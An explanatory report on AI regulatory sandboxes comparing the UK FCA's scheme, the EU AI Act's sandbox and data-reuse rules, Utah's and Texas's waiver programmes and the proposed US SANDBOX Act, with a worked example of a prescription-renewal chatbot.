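# International AI regulatory sandboxes: what they are, how they are run, and whether they help governments oversee advanced AI

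## What a regulatory sandbox is and where the idea came from

A regulatory sandbox is an arrangement in which a regulator supervises the testing of a new product for a limited time and on agreed terms. Financial regulators began using sandboxes in 2016, and lawmakers in the European Union and several US states have since written them into AI law. In an early British case, a firm wanted to send money from the UK to South Africa by converting pounds into a digital currency and then into rand, a method lawmakers did not have in mind when they wrote the rules on money transfer. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how British financial firms treat their customers, let the firm try it on a small scale. According to the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017), every transfer arrived within an hour, and the firm's best rates were 5% to 50% cheaper than the best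 alternative. The FCA made many of the firms testing such transfers promise a full refund if the money went missing. It also learned that swings in the digital currency's value or a shortage of exchanges could cause problems at a larger scale. Every firm in the scheme had to write a report at the end of its test, and the FCA reviewed the report before the firm decided whether to launch.

### What counts as a regulatory sandbox

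*National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) describes a sandbox as a supervised space where companies test an innovation in real-world conditions before it reaches the market. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox* (2015), which first proposed the idea, puts more emphasis on protecting the firm, describing a "safe space" for testing "without immediately incurring all the normal regulatory consequences". Customers in a live trial need separate safeguards because they are using an unproven product.

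A regulatory sandbox is easy to confuse with a software sandbox, an older term for an isolated computing environment that keeps an untested program from damaging outside systems. A regulatory sandbox, by contrast, often puts an untested product in front of a limited number of real people while the regulator watches. A project can use both, for instance by running a system in isolation before trying it on a few hundred customers.

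Sandboxes also differ from testbeds and private legal advice. Computertrends' *Ovlivněte podobu regulatorního AI sandboxu v Česku* reports how the Czech standards agency distinguished them in a questionnaire for organisations that might join its planned AI sandbox. A testbed is for technical checks using test data, benchmarks, simulations and measurements of accuracy or bias. It does not give participants an official interpretation of the law unless a competent regulator takes part. (The FCA's Digital Sandbox, which supplies market data to developers, is a testbed of this kind despite its name.) A private lawyer does interpret the law, but works only for the client and can represent that client in a dispute, whereas a regulator has to keep its institutional role even while it is helping. Sandbox participants remain responsible for obeying the law throughout. The results may clarify a firm's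 legal position, but they do not replace a certificate or a declaration that the product conforms to the rules.

A sandbox is hardest to distinguish from an innovation hub, an advice desk where a regulator's staff explain to firms how the rules apply to them. The FCA had opened such a desk a year before it proposed its sandbox, and by its own count had helped more than 175 businesses there. An advice desk doesn't supervise trials, but some sandboxes also offer little besides advice. In Denmark, the data-protection authority and the digitalisation agency run an AI sandbox together. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Automatiserede fortolkninger af EEG-signaler* describes the service as free access to expertise and guidance on a particular AI project, in this case a firm's software for reading EEGs, recordings of the brain's electrical activity. The service is more than an advice desk because the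 authorities follow one named project from beginning to end and close with a final report.

### From British finance to other regulators

The UK's Government Office for Science recommended looking into the idea of a regulatory sandbox, and the Treasury then asked the FCA whether one was feasible for financial services. Much of what the FCA proposed in November 2015 already existed in some form. It modelled its restricted licence, which lets a firm do only the business needed to run a test, on a process it already used for new banks. It noted that a US consumer-finance regulator was introducing something similar to the FCA's proposed letters promising not to take enforcement action. Informed consent, one of its options for protecting customers, came from clinical trials. The new part was combining these in one programme, with entry criteria, a case officer for each firm and a report at the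 end.

In making the case for a sandbox, the FCA argued that when firms cannot tell how a regulator will treat a new product, they launch later, raise less money and sometimes give up before testing anything. It supported this partly with figures from medical technology and drug development, where studies suggested that regulatory uncertainty could lengthen the time to market by about a third and cut company valuations by about 15%. Nobody had yet measured whether the same was true in finance.

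The sandbox opened for applications in June 2016. In its first two rounds, 146 firms applied and the FCA accepted 50, of which 41 went on to run tests. Start-ups without a licence used the sandbox most, but large firms also took part.

Other financial regulators moved quickly. Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, launched a sandbox the same month, according to Pinsent Masons' *MAS approves first fintech sandbox user*. Its first participant was PolicyPal, a start-up with an app for buying and managing insurance, which received a trial period from 2 March to 31 August 2017. PolicyPal was due to begin trading as a registered insurance broker the day after the trial ended, according to Insurance Business' *Insurtech startup PolicyPal is first graduate of MAS regulatory sandbox*. By 2020, the World Bank's *Four years and counting* had recorded 73 financial technology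 sandboxes in 57 countries. More than half dated from 2018 and 2019, and another fifth from the first half of 2020, so regulators were copying the model well before there was much evidence on how it performed.

Regulators outside finance took an interest even before the British sandbox had opened. Ofgem, the UK energy regulator, has slides on its website from February 2016 in which Ferguson (2016) laid out the FCA's plan. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, Marcelin's briefing for the European Parliament, lists transport, energy, telecommunications and health among the sectors that followed. The UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, has announced a London scheme in which up to ten makers of AI medical devices will use their devices in working hospitals and clinics under the regulator's oversight (*Pioneering AI health innovations regulatory sandbox launched*).

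Data-protection authorities matter most for what came next, because their sandboxes were among the first to deal mainly with AI. *From watchdogs to partners in tech innovation* (Paul and Åm, 2025) reports that Norway's authority created one in 2020 and takes about four projects a year. The title refers to a worry that recurs with every sandbox, that an authority which spends months helping a firm may later have to investigate it. For its first pilot, Sweden's data-protection authority, IMY, chose a regional health service and a university hospital that wanted to predict which heart-failure patients would be readmitted within 30 days. They planned to use federated machine learning, in which each hospital trains the model on its own records and shares the resulting model instead of the records. The text of privacy law doesn't settle by itself whether this is allowed.

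The most recent worldwide count, the Datasphere Initiative's *AI sandboxes and the private sector* (2026), reports 263 sandboxes in 93 countries, including 90 AI sandboxes in 39 countries. The organisation defines an AI sandbox as any "controlled learning environment" for testing AI systems or ways of governing them under set conditions. This definition does not require a regulator to be involved, so a count of regulatory sandboxes alone would probably be lower.

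### How AI law took it up

The European Commission included AI regulatory sandboxes in its April 2021 proposal for an AI Act, after the European Parliament had called for regulatory sandboxes in several resolutions since 2019. The EU adopted the Act in 2024. Genicot (2025), in *Implementing AI regulatory sandboxes*, mentions other EU laws from that year that include sandboxes, on subjects from net-zero technology to cyber resilience, but singles out the AI Act as the most ambitious because it makes sandboxes compulsory for every member state (the deadline is now 2 August 2027). In September 2026, the Commission proposed common principles for sandboxes in fields that EU legislation does not yet cover. The member states have since agreed on a set of them in a recommendation, which The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* summarises.

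Under the AI Act, an AI regulatory sandbox is a controlled framework that a competent authority sets up so that providers and prospective providers of AI systems can develop, train, validate and test an innovative system for a limited time under supervision. Testing may take place in real-world conditions where appropriate. The work follows a sandbox plan that the provider and the authority agree on. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter VI*, the plan sets out the objectives, conditions, timeframe, methodology and requirements of the work.

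This definition lets a firm enter earlier than the FCA's does, while it is still training its system and long before it has anything to show a customer. It also does not provide for waiving any rules, so the sandboxes it describes have quite different legal force from those in some US states. Utah's sandbox exists so that officials can waive laws for AI companies, and Texas and Wyoming also waive rules for AI.

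In the Act, the **competent authority** is the public body that the law puts in charge of a sandbox. In Spain, this is the AI supervision agency AESIA. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, a **provider** is whoever develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A company that sells software for reading X-rays is a provider, while a hospital that only buys and uses the software is not.

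The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. It is a **high-risk AI system** if it is used for a sensitive purpose listed in the Act, such as sorting job applicants, or if it is part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. High-risk systems must meet special requirements, and much of the practical work in an EU sandbox is finding out what those requirements mean for a particular product.

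A **general-purpose AI model** can do many different tasks, and developers can build it into many systems. The model underneath a chatbot, for example, may also draft contracts, write code and answer a bank's customers. An **AI agent** is an AI system that takes sequences of actions to reach a goal, for instance by running code or using online services. The 2024 Act has no separate category for agents, but its definition of an AI system is broad enough to include them. Its definition of a sandbox refers to AI systems and does not mention general-purpose models. This made little difference when the typical applicant was a small firm with a single product.

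### Three aims, and where they conflict

Supporters usually claim that a sandbox brings new products to market faster, protects the public, and teaches the regulator something it can use in guidance, rules or enforcement. The third claim, regulatory learning, came later. The FCA's 2015 proposal listed four benefits, all of which concerned firms, their investors or their customers. Two years later the FCA called the sandbox an experiment for itself as well as for the firms, and the 2024 AI Act lists evidence-based regulatory learning among the purposes of sandboxes. In Utah, it is close to being the main purpose. *Utah is studying AI in the wild today* (Banta, 2026) describes how the state lets companies test AI under custom-made oversight while officials work out which rules might be necessary.

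A single trial can serve all three aims, but a choice that favours one will sometimes hinder another. The FCA recognised this problem before it had admitted any participants. Asking customers for informed consent helps protect them, but it can also make the results less reliable. People who know they are in a test may behave differently, and cautious people may decline to take part, leaving a group more willing to take risks than the eventual market. The FCA preferred to decide on safeguards case by case.

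Utah's trial of automatic prescription renewals is a similar case with more at stake. Since January 2026, a chatbot from the company Doctronic has been handling requests to renew medicines that a doctor had already prescribed. State law allows only licensed professionals to prescribe, but the sandbox let officials waive that rule. Utah started the trial quickly, but without the people best placed to identify its risks. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the state's medical licensing board learned of the programme from the news, and that 11 of its members wrote in March asking the state to halt it. The board overseeing the trial had five AI specialists and no doctors.

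TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the first five months of data, which can support either side. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the physicians who checked those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. In the other 9%, or between six and seven of every hundred requests overall, they wanted more information first, such as a laboratory result. Those patients had a second check because a physician reviews every recommendation in this first phase. Doctronic expects to move soon to fully automatic renewals, which would be faster and cheaper but would remove that check. Unless physicians kept reviewing a sample, the change would also remove the data needed to judge the system. The system referred the remaining 28% of requests to a physician, and the physicians thought 31% of those referrals were overcautious. Reducing referrals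 would speed things up for patients but risk losing some that were needed. The state's AI office has said it is in no hurry to reduce them.

Some critics doubt that the three aims carry equal weight. The Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* (2026) describes a proposed US federal sandbox law as broad deregulation under the guise of innovation. This objection to one bill has much less force against a scheme like Denmark's, which offers guidance, but it suggests looking first at what a government gives up when it admits a firm to a sandbox.

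### The four steps

The FCA's proposal set out seven stages. The firm submits a proposal, and the FCA assesses it. They agree on the form of the test, including its limits, safeguards and measures of success, and the FCA gives permission to begin. The firm runs the test while the FCA monitors it. The firm then submits a final report. After the FCA reviews the report, the firm decides whether to offer the product more widely. Academic work on AI sandboxes often divides the process more coarsely into what happens before, during and after testing.

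Four steps describe nearly all the schemes in use. **Relief** is whatever the regulator grants the participant, which may be a waiver of a rule, a promise not to enforce or fine, or guidance on how a rule applies. **Selection** is the regulator's decision about who gets in. **Testing** takes place under supervision and within the agreed limits. At **exit**, the trial ends, someone writes up what happened, and the product goes to market, goes back for more work or is dropped. A firm goes through selection before it receives relief, but relief is listed first because the law fixes what a regulator can offer before anyone applies, and that largely determines which firms find it worth applying.

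## What the regulator grants and what it keeps

Legal relief ranges from an official's opinion on what a rule means to a signed permission to do something the law otherwise forbids. Either way, the regulator usually gives up only some of its own power to punish. The firm stays liable to anyone its test injures. The regulator does not insure against that harm, so if the firm can't pay, the injured people bear the loss.

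### Five forms of relief

Guidance is the weakest form of support a regulator can grant. The regulator tells the firm how it reads a rule, as the Danish authorities do in their sandbox, and the firm decides whether to follow the advice. Guidance doesn't change the law, so a court may later read the rule differently, and the firm then bears the cost, including compensation to anyone it has harmed. Guidance is still useful because a regulator is unlikely to pursue a firm for following the regulator's own advice.

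A restricted licence is the next step up. The FCA offered one, covering only the activity being tested, to start-ups that could not legally serve customers without authorisation. The firm pays for any harm, as it would under a full licence. The limits also protect people directly, because a company allowed to handle money for only 200 customers cannot lose anyone else's.

A regulator can leave a rule in force but promise not to discipline the firm for breaking it during the test. The letters the FCA proposed for this purpose covered only its own disciplinary action, so customers could still bring claims against the firm. Such a promise binds only the regulator that makes it, so another regulator can still act on the same conduct.

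Protection from fines is similar to a promise not to enforce, but the legislature writes it into law, so the firm doesn't have to rely on a regulator's goodwill. It is narrower in one respect, because the authority can still order the firm to change its product or stop the test, which a large company may fear more than the fine. The firm also remains liable for harm.

A waiver is the strongest form of relief. The rule stops applying to the firm for a set period, so conduct that would have broken it becomes lawful. The people the rule protected face a new risk, perhaps without knowing it. They can usually still sue the firm, but a claim that would have rested on a breach of the waived rule becomes harder to win, which is why regulators with better waiver schemes ask firms about insurance.

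Real agreements combine these forms. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* lists exemptions, capped penalties, safe harbours and cure periods. A safe harbour protects a firm from state enforcement as long as it follows negotiated rules. A cure period gives a firm time, such as 30 days, to fix a violation before any penalty.

### What the EU AI Act offers

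Under Article 57 of the AI Act, participants in a European AI sandbox mostly get guidance. In the amended text on ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* page, paragraphs 6 and 7 oblige the competent authority to help participants identify risks, test ways of reducing them and work out how to meet the Act's requirements, but the authority has no power to remove a requirement.

Under paragraph 11, the authority keeps all its supervisory and corrective powers. If testing reveals a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, that risk must be reduced. If it can't be reduced effectively, the authority can suspend the test or the firm's participation, temporarily or permanently, and must then inform the AI Office, the European Commission's department for supervising general-purpose models. Under the same paragraph, authorities must use their discretion in favour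 of innovation, within the limits of the law. So if a requirement has two defensible readings, the authority can choose the one that is easier for the firm.

Paragraph 12 keeps participants liable under EU and national law for any damage their experiment does to third parties. But authorities may not fine participants for infringing the AI Act if those participants keep to the sandbox plan and the terms of participation and follow the authority's guidance in good faith. This protection can extend to other laws. For example, a data-protection authority that actively took part in supervising the system and gave guidance on complying with privacy law cannot fine them under that law either. A firm that wants this wider protection has a reason to involve every relevant regulator from the start.

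The sentence on liability covers "providers and prospective providers", but the condition attached to the ban on fines mentions only prospective providers. This leaves it unclear whether the ban protects a company that already sells one AI system and brings another into the sandbox.

The Act's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its purpose, make clear that the omission of waivers was deliberate. Recital 139, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 57 AI Regulatory Sandboxes* reproduces, gives the purpose of the testing as "ensuring compliance" with the Act and other laws. Under the recital, participants should concentrate on questions where the law is uncertain. Such a sandbox does little for a firm that already knows a rule forbids its product, but it may greatly help one that can't tell whether its product complies, because that firm can act on the authority's answer without risking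 a fine.

Article 59 comes closest to a real exemption. European data-protection law restricts organisations from reusing personal data for a purpose other than the one they collected it for. Article 59 lets sandbox participants reuse lawfully collected data to develop, train and test an AI system, but only if the system serves a substantial public interest in public safety and health, the environment, energy, transport and critical infrastructure, or public services. This could cover a hospital group that wants to train a tumour-detection model on old scans, but not a retailer improving its product recommendations.

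The conditions are strict. The developer must need the data to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and must show that anonymised or synthetic data would not be enough. It must keep the data in a separate, protected environment, share none of the personal data created in the sandbox, and delete all the data when the project or the retention period ends. It may not use the processing to make decisions about the people concerned. The competent authority publishes a short summary of the project. The patients whose old scans are used still bear some risk, since they never agreed to this use and a leak would expose them, but the developer can't use the system to make decisions about their treatment while training it on their records.

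### Waivers in Utah, Texas and the UK

By contrast, the Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) lets a company with a regulatory mitigation agreement use or deploy AI "despite a law or rule that might impede" it. The state's AI office and the head of the agency that enforces the rule must both sign the agreement. For medical products, that agency is usually the Division of Professional Licensing.

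An agreement can last 12 months, and the original law allowed one extension of a year. The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), in force since 6 May 2026, allow two, for a maximum of three years. The amendments also created a milder option, the joint interpretation agreement, in which the office and the responsible agency settle how a rule applies to a product without waiving the rule. This is similar to what European authorities provide, but takes the form of a signed agreement.

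Some of the relief is modest. ElizaChat is an app that offers emotional support to pupils in participating school districts, and its conversations could stray into work that Utah law reserves for licensed therapists. The licensing rule still applies to the app, but TechBuzz News (2024) reported that the company's agreement gives it 30 days to correct any such breach and makes it responsible for connecting affected users with a licensed therapist.

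The medical pilots go further. On 5 October 2026 Utah announced three more, in which AI will draft pelvic-floor exercise plans, renew prescriptions and prescribe acne treatments. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), the state agrees not to enforce certain provisions on unlawful and unprofessional conduct, and only for the service described. Federal law and the professional standard of care still apply, and the agreements do not shield the companies from liability. Much of what Utah's officials sign is therefore a promise by one licensing agency not to enforce a rule, though they speak of setting the rule aside.

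Utah also keeps much of the control. The office must audit participants regularly and can end an agreement at any time, for any reason. Under the statute, the state is not responsible for damages arising from a pilot. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, companies running medical pilots must carry insurance that covers AI-related clinical risks or insure themselves, and they may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm in their terms of use. A patient who is harmed can therefore sue a company that should be able to pay.

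The power to cancel a pilot is useful only if the regulator is willing to use it. When the medical licensing board asked Utah to halt the first prescribing pilot, the state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argued that the pilot was safe because a physician was still reviewing every renewal, and added that the AI office had "absolute authority to modify or cancel" it. The board has only an advisory role. The AI office both negotiates pilots and decides whether to stop them, and one of its statutory purposes is to encourage responsible deployment of AI. The office has since begun presenting proposals to a working group of the board, and outside evaluators will also assess new applicants.

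Texas has its own waiver scheme under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026. The state's Department of Information Resources runs it, with the approval of whichever agency is responsible for the rule being waived. Tests can last up to 36 months, and the department can extend them for good cause. During that time, the attorney general and state agencies may not pursue a participant for breaking a waived rule. The Act's own prohibitions cannot be waived, including its bans on AI meant to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. The law firm Hooper Lundy counts Texas among the states with active sandboxes, but considers it unsettled who has authority there over AI tools used in medicine. A dispute like Utah's with its medical board could easily arise in Texas.

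In October 2025 the UK government proposed an AI Growth Lab, which would offer waivers across industries. Officials would temporarily change or suspend particular rules for AI products under supervision. Suggested fields included health care, transport, professional services and manufacturing. The government said that some protections, such as those for consumers, workers and fundamental rights, could not be waived, and it asked for views on whether it or regulators should run the lab. The plan needed new legislation because British regulators cannot set aside Acts of Parliament on their own authority. It would therefore go further than the FCA's sandbox, where the regulator could relax only its own rules.

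### The argument over the SANDBOX Act

Utah's AI office, which supports waivers, argues that most of the state's rules predate AI, so a rule can block a useful product for reasons unrelated to the harm it was meant to prevent. A supervised trial would show whether the rule needs changing and what should replace it. Hospital leaders add that the present system has problems of its own. In KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026), Dan Liljenquist of Intermountain Health, a health system working with the state, expects up to 40% of today's providers to retire by 2035, with too few new ones in training. If that forecast is roughly right, keeping every rule as it is would leave some patients without care.

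Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, introduced the SANDBOX Act on 10 September 2025 as the first part of a wider AI plan. The bill would apply the waiver model to federal rules. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* presented the bill as a way to simplify regulation for American developers "while preserving accountability". According to Lawfare, Cruz also stressed competition with China.

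Lawfare gives examples of the federal rules at stake. The US Chamber of Commerce wants to relax the requirement that lenders explain why they refused someone credit, because some AI models are hard to explain. Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives, wants the Federal Reserve to exempt generative AI from its 2011 guidance on how banks manage the risks of quantitative models. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, complains that transport rules often assume a human operator. A rule that assumes a driver may serve no purpose in a driverless car, so the transport example fits the supporters' argument well. The credit example fits it badly because a person refused a loan by an AI model needs an explanation at least as much as one refused by a bank clerk.

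Under the bill, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would have a year from enactment to set up the programme. According to the summary on congress.wiki (2025), applicants would have to describe the benefits and risks of their product and how they planned to reduce the risks. Federal agencies could then approve all or part of a request. LegisLetter's *S. 2750* mentions deadlines as short as 90 days. A waiver would last up to two years and could be renewed for a total of up to ten years. The programme would end after 12 years.

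The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, sees the bill as deregulation in disguise. In its critique, published on 22 September 2026, Nicole Alvarez and Adam Conner call the waiver mechanism unprecedented. Other opponents had earlier criticised particular features. In *The Rise of OIRA 2.0*, James Goodwin of the Center for Progressive Reform, which campaigns for stronger public protections, argues that the bill would let a White House office grant nearly limitless exemptions to individual businesses with little oversight. He expects exemptions to become political favours. A letter on the website of the WGA, the American screenwriters' union, argues that ten years is far longer than any pilot needs. The consumer group Public Citizen says the bill treats Americans as test subjects. Dozens of organisations signed a joint letter against the bill in December 2025.

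Cruz's claim that the bill preserves accountability predates the Center for American Progress's critique by a year and rests partly on the requirement that applicants explain how they will reduce risks. Nabil (2025), who supports sandboxes in general, criticizes this one in *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act*, written for the National Taxpayers Union. He argues that an AI sandbox is meant to let agencies experiment and learn so that they can write better rules, and that the bill risks missing this purpose by focusing too narrowly on job creation. Lawfare similarly observes that much of Cruz's public case for the bill would support deregulating AI in general, with or without a sandbox.

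The objection to how long the bill's waivers can last is the hardest to answer. A trial meant to find out whether a rule is still needed should produce an answer within two or three years, and Utah's law is based on the same assumption. A company in the eighth year of a waiver is in effect operating under a different law from its competitors. The objection to the bill's breadth is less certain, because the agencies that wrote the rules would review each request. Much depends on how freely they could refuse a request that the White House wanted to grant.

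For now the question is mostly theoretical. The last action LegisLetter lists for Cruz's bill is its referral to the Commerce Committee on the day he introduced it. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027. The next Congress will be less friendly to it, since Democrats won both chambers in November, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. State sandboxes therefore still cannot waive federal rules.

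### One medical chatbot under two laws

In Utah, Doctronic is piloting a chatbot that renews prescriptions. It asks the patient about side effects, checks for interactions with other medicines and, if it finds no problem, sends the renewal to a pharmacist. The Utah office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in its title, shows what the state gave up.

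The agreement lets the chatbot authorise prescription renewals for Utah residents for 12 months. The Division of Professional Licensing promises not to treat this as unlicensed practice. It makes the same promise to doctors whose names appear on the prescriptions, as long as they have no direct contact with the patient and do not otherwise break the rules. The chatbot is also exempt from parts of the telehealth law, including the duty to create medical records and make them available to each patient. The records exemption removes a protection for patients, however good the chatbot's decisions are.

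The rest of the agreement mostly lists what stays in force. Doctronic must still follow privacy, cybersecurity and disclosure laws. It may not sell patients' data or use it for advertising, even with the names removed. Anyone the system harms can seek any legal remedy against the company, and so can every part of the state government except the licensing division. The company also agrees to cover claims against the AI office and the division that arise from the pilot. If it breaks the terms and cannot produce an adequate plan to fix the problem, the agreement becomes void and the division can enforce the law as usual.

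In an EU country, the company would first agree on a sandbox plan with the national authority. Software that guides treatment often counts as a medical device that needs outside assessment, and if the chatbot does, it is also a high-risk AI system. The authority would help the company understand what the AI Act requires, for example on accuracy and human oversight. It could not let the chatbot prescribe, because national law decides who may prescribe and Article 57 gives a sandbox authority no power to change that. If only doctors may sign a prescription renewal, the chatbot could prepare one for a doctor to sign.

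Bringing the health regulator into the sandbox wouldn't solve this. Its involvement could protect the company from fines under health law only where the regulator had given guidance on how to comply, and it can hardly advise a company to do what the law prohibits.

The company would have more freedom to reuse data in the EU. Health is one of the fields listed in Article 59, so the company could ask to develop the chatbot with patient records that a hospital had collected for treatment, subject to the conditions on isolation and deletion. Utah's agreement has no comparable provision, but it relaxes the rule on who may prescribe, which the EU leaves unchanged.

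Suppose the chatbot misses a dangerous drug interaction and a patient ends up in hospital. The patient can claim against the company in both the EU and Utah. If the company followed its plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, the European authority cannot fine it under the AI Act. But the authority must make sure the company fixes the fault, and can suspend the test if the company can't. Utah's licensing division would take no action over the authorised renewals as long as the company had kept to its agreement, but the AI office could end the pilot that day.

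At first, the two trials might look almost the same to a patient. During the first phase of Utah's pilot, a doctor in either place could catch the error before the prescription reached a pharmacist. But Utah's agreement allows the doctor to step back from this check once the results are good enough. In the EU country, the legislature would have to change the prescribing law before the doctor could do so.

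## Who gets in: application, selection and cost

An authority must admit a firm before the firm can get any of this relief. In the EU, Implementing Regulation 2026/2487, which the Commission adopted on 10 November 2026, now governs admission to every sandbox under the AI Act. Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), on a Norwegian site that follows EU law, reproduces the regulation's recitals, which explain how authorities should choose among applicants and what they may charge.

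### From form to decision

Suppose a 30-person company in Ljubljana has built software that ranks job applicants. The AI Act classes this use as high-risk, and the company can't tell how much control over the ranking it has to give recruiters. It would apply to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, which is responsible for setting up the country's AI sandboxes. According to AKOS's *Regulatory sandboxes for artificial intelligence systems*, the agency will issue a public call for proposals and bring in other authorities that know the subject.

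Any provider that the AI Act covers can apply, and so can a firm that intends to become one. newmoney's *ΕΕ*, a Greek business report on the regulation, explains that the system must either not be on the market yet or be changing so substantially that it needs a new check. If the Ljubljana company already sells its software, it can't use the sandbox to deal with complaints about the current version. This restriction makes sense in a scheme meant to help products reach the market, but it also excludes the systems with the longest record of use on real people.

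artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 58* allows a provider to apply together with a deployer, an organisation that uses the system. The Ljubljana company might apply with a recruitment agency, since the right amount of human control depends on how recruiters work.

The Act does not limit entry to high-risk systems. Genicot asks which systems the sandboxes are for, since they are open to any provider who meets the criteria but exist largely to help with compliance. A firm whose system has few obligations under the Act would gain little from months of compliance help, so most serious applicants will probably have high-risk systems or be unsure whether they do.

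Eligible applications then compete on merit. The authority considers whether the project needs a sandbox, for example because a legal requirement is unclear or the firm has nowhere suitable to test. It also considers how much it would learn about the sector and the technology, and whether the results would be useful to other firms. The Ljubljana company should do well on both counts, because every maker of recruitment software faces the same question about human control.

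Authorities also consider the public interest, the maturity of the proposal and how innovative the system is. The public interest can include a project's contribution to European competitiveness. Using a familiar technique in a new field counts as innovation, and so does a new way of complying with the law, protecting fundamental rights or making a system safer. An ordinary ranking program with a new method of detecting discrimination could therefore be admitted.

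The recitals attach no weights to these criteria, so authorities have a lot of discretion. They may add other criteria if they can justify them, and may periodically favour particular sectors, especially in the early years. To keep practice consistent across the 27 member states, the regulation requires authorities to use common templates from the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where the member states coordinate their work on the Act. An authority may adjust a template only where a project strictly requires it.

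The authority must answer an application within three months. A rejected firm can appeal under national law, arguing that the authority misapplied the eligibility rules or chose wrongly among the candidates. The firm has a right to be heard, to see its file and to receive reasons. An appeal court can more easily check whether a product was already on sale than whether one project would have taught the authority more than another.

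Capacity may matter more than any of the criteria. Article 58 requires sandboxes to keep up with demand, but the new regulation lets authorities consider their resources when deciding how many applicants to accept. An authority that can take only about four projects a year, like Norway's, could reject a suitable fifth one without breaking any rule.

### What it costs

Small and medium-sized enterprises, which in EU law have fewer than 250 staff and limited turnover or assets, take part free of charge. Those with a registered office or branch in the EU also get priority, but must still meet the criteria. The authority may recover exceptional costs, but it must warn the firm in advance. The same terms apply to public bodies, so a city testing its own software for allocating social housing would normally pay nothing.

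Larger companies may have to pay a fee, which can equal what the authority spends on them. The authority must tell them the amount before they start. The European Commission's draft *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025) was vaguer, referring in its recitals to costs that were "fair, transparent and proportionate". A fee for some officials' time will deter few large companies. A developer of advanced AI is more likely to worry about what it would have to disclose.

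A company from outside the EU needs an authorised representative inside it, who agrees in writing to take responsibility for the company's compliance with European rules. newmoney reports that such companies must also pay the fees. A ten-person start-up from Toronto would therefore pay fees that the Ljubljana company does not, and would have no priority unless it opened a branch in the EU.

In the sandbox that the AI Office may set up at EU level, priority also extends to small mid-caps, which are companies too large to count as small or medium-sized enterprises but with fewer than 750 staff. This wider priority group still excludes the large technology companies.

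### How the FCA chose

The FCA's sandbox in Britain started with five entry tests, which the European criteria closely resemble. The FCA asked whether the product was meant for the financial services industry, whether it was new or significantly different from existing products, and whether consumers stood to benefit. It also asked whether the firm needed a sandbox, and whether it had done enough preparatory work on the product, the rules and the risks.

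The FCA published signs that would count for or against an applicant on each test. A market search that found many similar products counted against the claim to be new. A firm that could get its answer without a live test did not need a sandbox. A product that looked designed to get around the rules would fail the test of consumer benefit. These signs give a rejected firm something specific to dispute, unlike a general criterion such as "innovative character".

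In its first two rounds, the FCA accepted about a third of applicants, and 28% of all applicants went on to run a test. Banks also affected who could test. They had refused to open accounts for several of the firms, and a payments company has trouble running a test without a bank account.

The main difference between the two sets of criteria is regulatory learning. The FCA's tests concerned the firm, its product and its customers, while a European authority may choose a project for what the authority would learn from it. An authority that already has three medical imaging projects therefore has good reason to prefer a less interesting proposal from a field it knows nothing about.

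A regulator that offers waivers also has to consider the risks of a test. Utah's law requires an applicant to show that it has the expertise and money to run the test responsibly, that the potential benefits may outweigh the risks of relaxed enforcement, and that it has a plan for monitoring and reducing those risks. An EU authority can be less strict about admission because its participants must still follow the rules.

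### Who volunteers, and what the regulator therefore sees

Companies join sandboxes voluntarily. Lauren Fahy's case study of the FCA's scheme, *Fostering regulator–innovator collaboration at the frontline* (2022), finds that the regulator's reputation influences firms' decisions to join.

When a firm applies to a sandbox, it tells an authority that could punish it about a product that may break the law. An applicant doesn't have a sandbox plan yet, so the AI Act's protection from fines doesn't cover it. If the authority rejects the application, the firm has disclosed a possible legal problem and received nothing in return. The authority has to keep business information confidential, but the firm still needs to trust that its application won't prompt an investigation. The FCA had an advantage in earning that trust because many firms already knew its advice desk. Many of the new AI authorities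 will need the same trust but haven't dealt with AI companies before.

Voluntary entry also limits what a regulator can learn from the results. A company that expects its product to pass has little to fear from supervision and can benefit from advice, but one that suspects its product discriminates, or has decided to ignore the law until somebody complains, will probably stay away.

Because companies choose whether to apply, serious faults can be much rarer among the products authorities see in a sandbox than in the market. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 companies each make one recruitment product, and 200 of the products have a serious fault. If 10% of the companies with sound products apply, but only 2% of those with faulty ones, the authorities receive 80 sound applications and 4 faulty ones. About 5% of the products they see have a serious fault, compared with 20% in the market.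 Sandboxes will underrepresent faulty products whenever the companies that make them are less willing to apply. Selecting for maturity is likely to widen the gap, since a company with a polished proposal has probably also looked for faults.

Some of the other criteria skew the mix of products in different ways. An authority that selects for legal uncertainty will see a higher share of hard cases than exists in the market, and one that selects for novelty will see fewer ordinary products. Free entry and priority for small companies also favour those companies over large ones. As a result, an authority is less likely to find a fault in a large company's hiring system through a sandbox, even though that fault could affect far more people than one in the Ljubljana company's system.

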